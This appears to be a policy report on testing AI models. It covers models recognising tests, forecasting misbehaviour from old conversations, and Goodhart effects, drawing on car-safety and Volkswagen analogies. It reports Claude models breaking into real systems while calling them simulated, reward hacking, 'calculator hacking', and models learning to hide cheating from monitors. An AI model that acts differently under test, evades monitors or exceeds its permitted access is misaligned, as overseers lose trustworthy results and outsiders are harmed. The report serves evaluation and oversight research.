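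## Can a model be tested if it can tell it is being tested?

Testers can still learn from a model that recognises a test, but its results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Frontier models can usually tell test conversations from real ones when researchers ask them to, but how often this changes their behaviour is much less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers reported a method that largely avoids the problem for ordinary conversations by having an unreleased model continue real past ones. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during tests, in some cases while describing those systems as simulated.

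### Why required tests are easy to recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It distorts results if the model then behaves differently. A model that refuses harmful requests more often in tests than in real use will look safer than it is, and one that hides an ability will look less capable. A model can also look less safe than it is if it acts recklessly in a test because nothing there is real.

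Required tests are especially exposed to this problem. A regulator that wants to compare companies, or one company's models over time, has a reason to reuse the same questions. Once the questions are public, people copy and discuss them online, and developers may collect those pages as training data. A later model may then have been trained on the questions together with the name of the test.

New questions do little to disguise a test if they look like the old ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and it recognised private tests as easily as public ones. China requires developers to update their question banks every month, but a blunt one-line question about a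 listed risk may still look like a test after it is reworded.

### How well models notice tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

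The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so current scores may be higher.

How often a model classifies a task as a test depends on how researchers phrase the question. GPT-5.4 almost never classified two sets of job-like tasks as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about the request's origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions that worked best for each model. They regard the scores as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test without prompting, provided it answers honestly.

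Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The rates vary widely with the model and the test:

- Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of runs when they gave open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) benchmarks of harmful requests.
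- Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found at least weak signs of awareness in 0.2 to 6.1 per cent of answers from six open-weight models to an honesty benchmark.
- *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.
- Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training, according to Li and colleagues.

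Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of an Anthropic model (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. A law that requires outside evaluation needs to let evaluators decline to reach a verdict, or it will favour those who give one anyway.

Low rates are not necessarily reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues compared the six models' internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or an evaluation. They used the difference to score other prompts, and in every model the scores separated benchmark questions from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But the scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below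 0.19.

The internal signal may also be weaker evidence of test awareness than it seems. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that measures of this kind respond overwhelmingly to typical benchmark layout and fail on free-form prompts. A model may have an internal signal that a prompt looks like an exam question without recognizing that it is being tested.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

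Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to suspicion of fake content. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their safety scores. Recognising a test can also have the opposite effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

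Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1 per cent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Feng and colleagues found a reason to be careful with experiments that alter a model's internal activity. They identified the 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, then held those neurons at their usual level for the rest of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. This could easily be read as evidence that awareness of being tested had caused the refusals.

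But refusals also fell in runs where the model had not mentioned a test, and remarks about being tested accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the drop. About half the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. When the researchers preserved that contribution, many refusals returned while remarks about tests stayed rare. An experiment that suppresses awareness may therefore weaken refusals directly and make awareness look more important than it is.

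A model can also stop mentioning tests and still treat them differently. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detectable remark about tests from the models' reasoning, one model still added the notes 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the researchers built this flaw into the models, the experiment shows that the problem is possible but doesn't show that it is common. However, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as though it was aware of being tested, with no trace of that awareness in its reasoning.

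The evidence that models notice tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change their behavior as a result. This only partly reassures a regulator, who has to decide about one particular model. Even if 20 of 25 models behave the same way in both settings, the regulator still needs to know whether that model will.

### Testing a new model in old conversations

If invented conversations look artificial, developers can use real ones. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI in five steps:

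1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another AI model count each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, count in the same way in real conversations and compare.

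The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. To measure detection, they had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or real use. To measure spoken awareness, they used a monitor to find reasoning that described the situation as a test of the model's alignment. To measure metagaming, they used another monitor to find reasoning about how the model's overseers would judge it.

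| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Spoken awareness | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

In the simulation, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real conversations. Even at 2.6 times the real rate, GPT-5.2 would have classified only about 14 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all the traditional tests. The simulation was slightly easier than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies would come from an older model and might look less natural to the new one.

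### How accurate the forecasts were

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For some kinds of prohibited content, OpenAI also had a traditional test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. In those cases, the simulation was right 12 times out of 13, compared with seven for the traditional test.

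The predicted rates were less precise, though generally within a factor of two to five. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

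The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

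For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because many rates hardly changed between the two models. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. OpenAI also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results.

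The automated search for new problems has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the search on a simulation of that release and found that the search would have revealed the behaviour before the release.

Tools make simulation harder because an agent's next step depends on what the tools return. Letting an untested model use live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had an AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only network access. With these, the judge was wrong 49.5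 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A developer could use this method to test a model before its own staff start working with it, a stage at which the laws on frontier models barely require testing.

Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 public ones from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from the public data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator with access to an unreleased model could therefore make rough forecasts without seeing private messages.

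### What old conversations cannot show

Past conversations show only how people used earlier models. If a new model can operate laboratory equipment and the old one could not, no earlier user will have asked for help with that. Nobody can observe such uses until people have the model, which is a reason to release it to a small group first, as Joey KL suggests in a post on the forum LessWrong.

Testing is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for this, but that still would not cover dangers that arise only from a model's new abilities.

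The method also measures how a model tends to behave, not what it can do. Few ChatGPT users are trying to make a nerve agent, so a low rate of harmful replies is little guide to how much the model could help someone who was. Testers still need to elicit dangerous capabilities directly, in tests that a model may well recognise.

### Why more of the same tests may not help

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that a regulator who distrusts a test cannot solve the problem by asking for a longer one if models can still recognise test conditions. The paper calls the setting (test or real use) the "regime" and the clues that reveal it "regime leakage".

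Suppose one model always behaves safely and another does so only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, both produce the same results, and the tester cannot tell which one they have, however many tests they run.

In the paper's notation, the condition for this risk is *I*(*Z*; *R*) > 0, where *Z* is the record of the interaction, *R* is the regime, and *I* is the amount of information that one gives about the other. Weak clues may be enough, because they can add up over a long interaction. Santos-Grueiro also derives an upper limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and real use, based on how much information about the regime reaches the parts of the model that shape its decisions. This is only a limit, so a model that has the information may still behave the same way in both settings.

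Extra tests are more useful if recognition is imperfect. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 per cent of the requests it takes to be real, but recognises 95 per cent of test questions and answers all of those safely. In a test of 1,000 questions, it will mistake about 50 for real requests and misbehave on about five of them. A tester who investigates those five failures may discover the problem.

Suppose a model behaves more safely when it can tell it is being tested, so that it gives unsafe answers to 0.5 per cent of test questions but 10 per cent of questions in ordinary use. It would score 99.5 per cent, far above China's 90 per cent pass mark for safe answers, so a rule based only on the score would not detect the problem. Using 100,000 questions would leave the score at about 99.5 per cent and make the regulator even more confident in a failure rate 20 times too low.

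Santos-Grueiro tried training models to rely less on clues about whether they were being tested. In two open-weight models with deliberately created flaws, this reduced the bad behaviour without measurably reducing their usefulness. The effect was uneven, and some flaws disappeared and then returned as the training pressure increased. The paper concludes that such training cannot guarantee safety and that testers should also examine what happens inside the model.

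### When a model takes the real world for a test

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

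All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same contractor, Irregular. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
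|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Described them as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
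| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Described it as simulated, then realised that it was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried repeatedly to abort the task, then broke into an outsider's machine | Described it as part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 came close to the right conclusion early on, when it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence out of context, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were accompanied by reasoning in which it clearly judged the systems to be real.

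In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. Its 9 September assessment, written after it had learned more, instead identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which favours evidence that justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

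The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers edited the record of a run and let the model continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead with publishing about 45 per cent of the time, about as often as before. It dropped the plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

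Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system. A notice prohibiting access cut the share of runs in which it did so from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from the same point.

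This account comes from Anthropic, which has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Such incidents can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

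Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since built an entirely simulated exercise of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

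Those rates are hard to interpret because, in every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right. The models might act more carefully against systems they recognised as real, but Mythos 5 had failed to recognise real systems for most of a run that lasted many hours. Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, since many of its training tasks take place in simulations and may have taught models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

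## What happens when passing the test becomes the goal?

A company that has to pass a test will usually put more effort into whatever the test measures. Safety improves if this effort is additional, but if the company diverts it from risks that nobody tests, safety can get worse while the score goes up.

The general rule behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden*, says roughly that once people use a measure as a target, it stops reliably measuring what they designed it for. For example, a test of 50 French words is a fair guide to a pupil's vocabulary until the teacher hands out the list. Hochberg notes that the law doesn't predict when or how a measure will fail. Economic theory and the history of car testing give more detail.

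### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model. In it, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, and the worker has limited time and attention. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by drawing attention away from the other tasks.

Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Suppose the exam measures basic skills exactly and nobody can measure thinking skills. The best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is then:

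bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively, and *d* is how much effort on thinking skills each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If *B*₁ is 5, *B*₂ is 8 and each hour of drilling basic skills displaces half an hour of work on thinking, the best bonus is 5 − 8 × 0.5 = 1. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is −1, and the school should discourage drilling even though drilling is useful. But if the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be higher than 5.

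Sometimes the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a job done without that attention is worthless, and any bonus for speed would make the builder stop paying attention to detail, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price. This result depends on the assumption that people do some good work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. A fixed price would achieve nothing with a builder who did no work without a bonus.

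### When a required test helps and when it harms

The same assumption matters for safety laws. Suppose a firm faces two risks, and the law requires a test for one of them. The expected harm from each risk is 100 ÷ (1 + effort), so the first units of effort reduce harm the most.

| Effort on tested risk | Effort on untested risk | Harm from tested risk | Harm from untested risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
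| 5 | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Without any law, a careful firm might split ten units of effort evenly between the tested and untested risks. If a required test leads it to move to a 9 to 1 split, total harm rises from 33.3 to 60, even though its test result improves. A careless firm might spend only one unit on each risk. If the test makes it add eight units to the tested risk, total harm falls from 100 to 60. Both firms end up with the same split and test result, but the law increased total harm in the first case and reduced it in the second. If the careless firm also gives up its single unit on the untested risk, as in the last row, the public would have been safer without the law.

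A law that produces a 9 to 1 split makes things worse if the firm would have voluntarily spent more than about 2.3 units on each risk, and better if it would have spent less. Regulators can rarely observe what a firm would have done without the law, so the law's effect is hard to judge from test results.

A developer that hires people to write the 2,000 questions required by China's chatbot standard adds to its safety effort. But if it reassigns its biosecurity specialists to write them, it diverts effort from weapons risks, which the standard does not specifically cover.

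### The side of the car that nobody tested

The US government has rated cars in frontal crashes since the 1970s by driving them at 35 mph into a barrier as wide as the car. In 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, added a test with a barrier covering only 40 per cent of the car's width. Almost all new cars eventually did well in it. But IIHS's *Using real-world crash data to develop new crash tests* (2019) describes a 2009 study of cars rated good in this test. Nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured front-seat occupants of these cars involved only a small part of the front end. In 2012, the institute therefore introduced a "small overlap" test, which drives a car at 40 mph into a barrier covering a quarter of its width on the driver's side. This imitates hitting a tree or pole with the front corner.

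The first 11 models tested were luxury or near-luxury cars that manufacturers could legally sell under federal safety rules. According to NPR's *Luxury cars do poorly in new type of crash test* (2012), two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among the four rated poor.

No law required cars to pass the test, but manufacturers had a commercial reason to improve them. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) collected sales figures from 158 dealers after the Volvo S60 earned a good rating. The dealers sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after. Weekly sales vary, so the test may not explain the whole rise. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

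IIHS researchers then ran the small overlap test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side (Mueller and Nolan, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, 2016). One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that the crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and that the passenger door opened. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only where the test would hit.

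The RAV4 did well on both sides in the older 40 per cent test. IIHS explains that countries where people drive on the left run this test on the opposite side, so a car sold worldwide has to be strong on both. At the time, only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left.

The manufacturers' choice was not necessarily cynical. Toyota told Cars.com that it had taken immediate steps on the driver's side instead of waiting until it could re-engineer both sides (Meier, 2016, *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*). IIHS had encouraged such quick fixes because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. The study also compared two sides of the same car, not the passenger's side before and after a redesign, so it did not show that passengers had lost protection. Most manufacturers may have improved the tested side and left the other unchanged.

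The driver's-side test seems to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger. IIHS added a passenger's-side test in 2017, and by 2023 almost every new vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

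IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements prompted by five of its crash and roof tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS attributes the entire rise in the share of good-rated vehicles to the tests, so the estimate is too high if manufacturers would have made some of the improvements anyway.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

The RAV4's driver's-side result was accurate for that side, but in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the official results were inaccurate even for the pollution they were supposed to measure.

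The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them on routes chosen to represent conditions in major American cities. One of the two Volkswagens tested emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

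In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level in normal driving. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. It agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

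The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the same pollutant in ordinary driving, and more laboratory tests would have missed it. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its checks would also screen for such software.

European officials were already preparing to require on-road tests. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the working group drafting the new EU procedure. On-road tests became part of the EU's approval process for new car models in 2017. A manufacturer can still tune a car to the conditions that count in such a test, but an ordinary drive is much harder for software to recognise than a laboratory procedure.

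### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers, like carmakers, often know in advance what a test will cover, and many models can detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Someone at Volkswagen had to write that software, but an AI model may learn in training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A law that punishes only deliberate cheating would not cover such cases.

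Carmakers and regulators also learn from accidents. IIHS found the gap in its tests because thousands of people die in car crashes every year and investigators record how. AI developers have similar evidence about common failures, such as false answers, because they can study real conversations. They have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a gap in the tests for catastrophic risks could last until the first catastrophe.

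Measurement is also harder for AI systems. The researchers in West Virginia could measure nitrogen oxides on the road because these gases have the same chemistry there as in a laboratory. No instrument can measure how much a chatbot in public use adds to the risk of a chemical attack.

AI systems are in some ways easier to test and correct than cars. A crash test destroys a car, while a tester can run the same model on thousands of variations of a request. A developer can also correct a hosted model for all its users at once, but Toyota could not rebuild the RAV4s already on the road. However, testers have less time with AI because developers now replace models within months. IIHS took about four years to publish its finding on the untested side, and an AI model would probably be obsolete by then.

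### A proof that untested qualities suffer

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this problem. The developer takes the place of the employer, the model is the worker, and the training score is the bonus. They make five assumptions:

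1. The quality of the model's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and safety.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The model responds to the evaluation.
4. It has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. If it uses several tools, many pairs of tools create new dimensions, such as whether it passes the right data from one to the other.

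The first four are enough for the main result. The model never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated dimension, and usually puts in less, so its work is worse overall than it could be. This holds whatever training method the developer uses.

How much worse depends on a number called λ, which describes how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. At λ = 0 the model would act entirely on the developer's real goals, and at λ = 1 it would care only about the score. If a dimension really deserves weight *w* and the evaluation gives it weight *r*, the model acts as if its weight were:

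- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*w* if it does not

The earlier example with ten units of effort fits this model. Suppose both risks matter equally, the evaluation gives the tested one its proper weight, and λ is 0.5. The tested risk then counts twice as much as the untested one, and the AI system divides its effort about 6 to 4. Total harm is 34.3, only 3 per cent above the minimum of 33.3. A 9 to 1 split would require a λ of 0.96. The proof guarantees some loss, but the loss may be small if training has led the system to give weight to more than its score.

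Wang and Huang also prove that evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions as models get more tools. With *T* tools, there are at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact in a way that matters. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer that runs five checks per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. If only one pair in ten matters, the same number of checks per tool could cover up to 84 per cent with 100 tools. Wang and Huang treat α as an unspecified constant, so the proof doesn't show how quickly coverage falls for real agents.

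One objection is that a developer could score the final result as a whole without checking each tool. One reply is that a single score gives the model only one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. This reply is weak, because if the score gave every dimension its proper weight, raising it would improve the work in the way the developer wanted. A road test, for example, gives one figure for nitrogen oxides that reflects every hill and traffic jam on the route. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to build an equally faithful score for a general-purpose AI agent.

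Wang and Huang's model has other limits, some of which they acknowledge. Work on a tested quality can improve an untested one. In the earlier example, if each unit spent on the tested risk were also worth half a unit on the untested one, the 9 to 1 split would leave total harm of about 25 instead of 60. Wang and Huang suggest experiments but report none. They conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable AI models would put effort into making themselves harder to evaluate. They study AI models in training, so their results apply to companies facing a required test only by analogy. Holmstrom and Milgrom, however, developed the original theory for people and firms.

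### When a penalty teaches a model to hide

A developer that finds its model cheating may penalise the model in training each time a monitor catches it. The model may then stop cheating, or learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hochberg works out when each will happen. (Fines that discourage companies from testing at all are a separate problem.)

In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent works on tasks, some of which are impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that the task is impossible. The agent receives 1 for succeeding or for cheating successfully. The table shows its average payoff on a task it knows is impossible. In this invented example, cheating lowers the payoff by 0.05, hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.05, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating but only 30 per cent of hidden cheating.

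| Action | No penalty | No reward if caught | Cheating never rewarded | No reward if caught, 0.8 for a true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Try honestly and give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Open cheating earns an agent the most reward until training adds a penalty for being caught. Hidden cheating then earns more, and training gradually shifts the agent towards it. The agent still cheats on all the tasks, but the monitor now flags 30 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent, which looks like a large improvement.

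This happens when the difference between the two detection rates (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6) is greater than the reward lost by hiding (0.05), and hidden cheating brings more reward than giving up. To remove hidden cheating's advantage over giving up here, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 per cent of it.

The penalty works better on tasks the agent can solve. If honest work subtracts 0.2 from the reward, an honest success is worth 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 from hidden cheating. If the agent is unsure whether it can solve the task, the average reward for honest work is lower, and hidden cheating becomes the better choice once the agent thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above one in four. Hochberg also predicts that hidden cheating may be rare at first and spread over time. A test soon after the penalty begins could therefore give a reassuring result that is out of date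 a few weeks later.

The last two columns of the table show alternatives. A developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for example by stopping the agent from editing the tests that grade its code. The developer can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and check a sample of those reports. The second approach worked less reliably in simulations of a single neural network. By the end of training, honest reports had failed to replace hidden cheating in about half the runs with one training method and in all the runs with another. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

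OpenAI has adopted part of this approach since the break-in at Hugging Face. Its expanded graders also reward models for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely. Separately, when its misalignment monitors flag a model's behaviour, it leaves training rewards unchanged so that models don't learn to evade the monitors.

Hochberg suggests checking whether a penalty has worked by comparing the training monitor with a second monitor not used in training. Suppose the training monitor catches 30 per cent of hidden cheating and the second catches 70 per cent. If the agent secretly cheats in a fifth of its runs, the second monitor will flag 8 percentage points more of all runs (0.2 × 0.4). The West Virginia road tests exposed Volkswagen similarly, because their results differed from those in the laboratory. The comparison fails if the agent evades both monitors or recognises when it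 is being checked. Results from a mandated test are ambiguous in the same way if the developer trains its model on that test, since a higher score can mean that the model has improved or that it has learned what the test misses.

Experiments show that models can learn to hide cheating. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a model whenever a second model detected cheating in its reasoning. The penalty at first made the model more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, however, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to do so.

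Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which researchers penalised coding models using a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The models earned rewards for passing a visible test of their code, while the researchers kept other tests hidden. In 119 runs, the final model had a low deception score. In 75 of those, the share of solutions that passed all the tests was more than 10 percentage points below the share that passed the visible one. Of the 119 runs, 67 also scored low on a second check, which used the original model to read the trained model's answers, and 33 of those 67 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

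Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 comparable runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty, so these results don't show that penalties made hiding more common. Behaviour was better in runs with stronger penalties, but a low deception score was still a poor way to identify the models that had improved.

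## How well do companies test when they comply?

Only a few developers publish enough to show that they test their models even somewhat thoroughly. In July 2026, an expert panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, and the six other companies it graded got a D+ or lower. A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, because the law may allow poor tests. By early December 2026, the European Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had denied a watchdog's claim that it had broken California's SB 53.

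### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the standard in the EU's Code of Practice. Three of them had described their methods:

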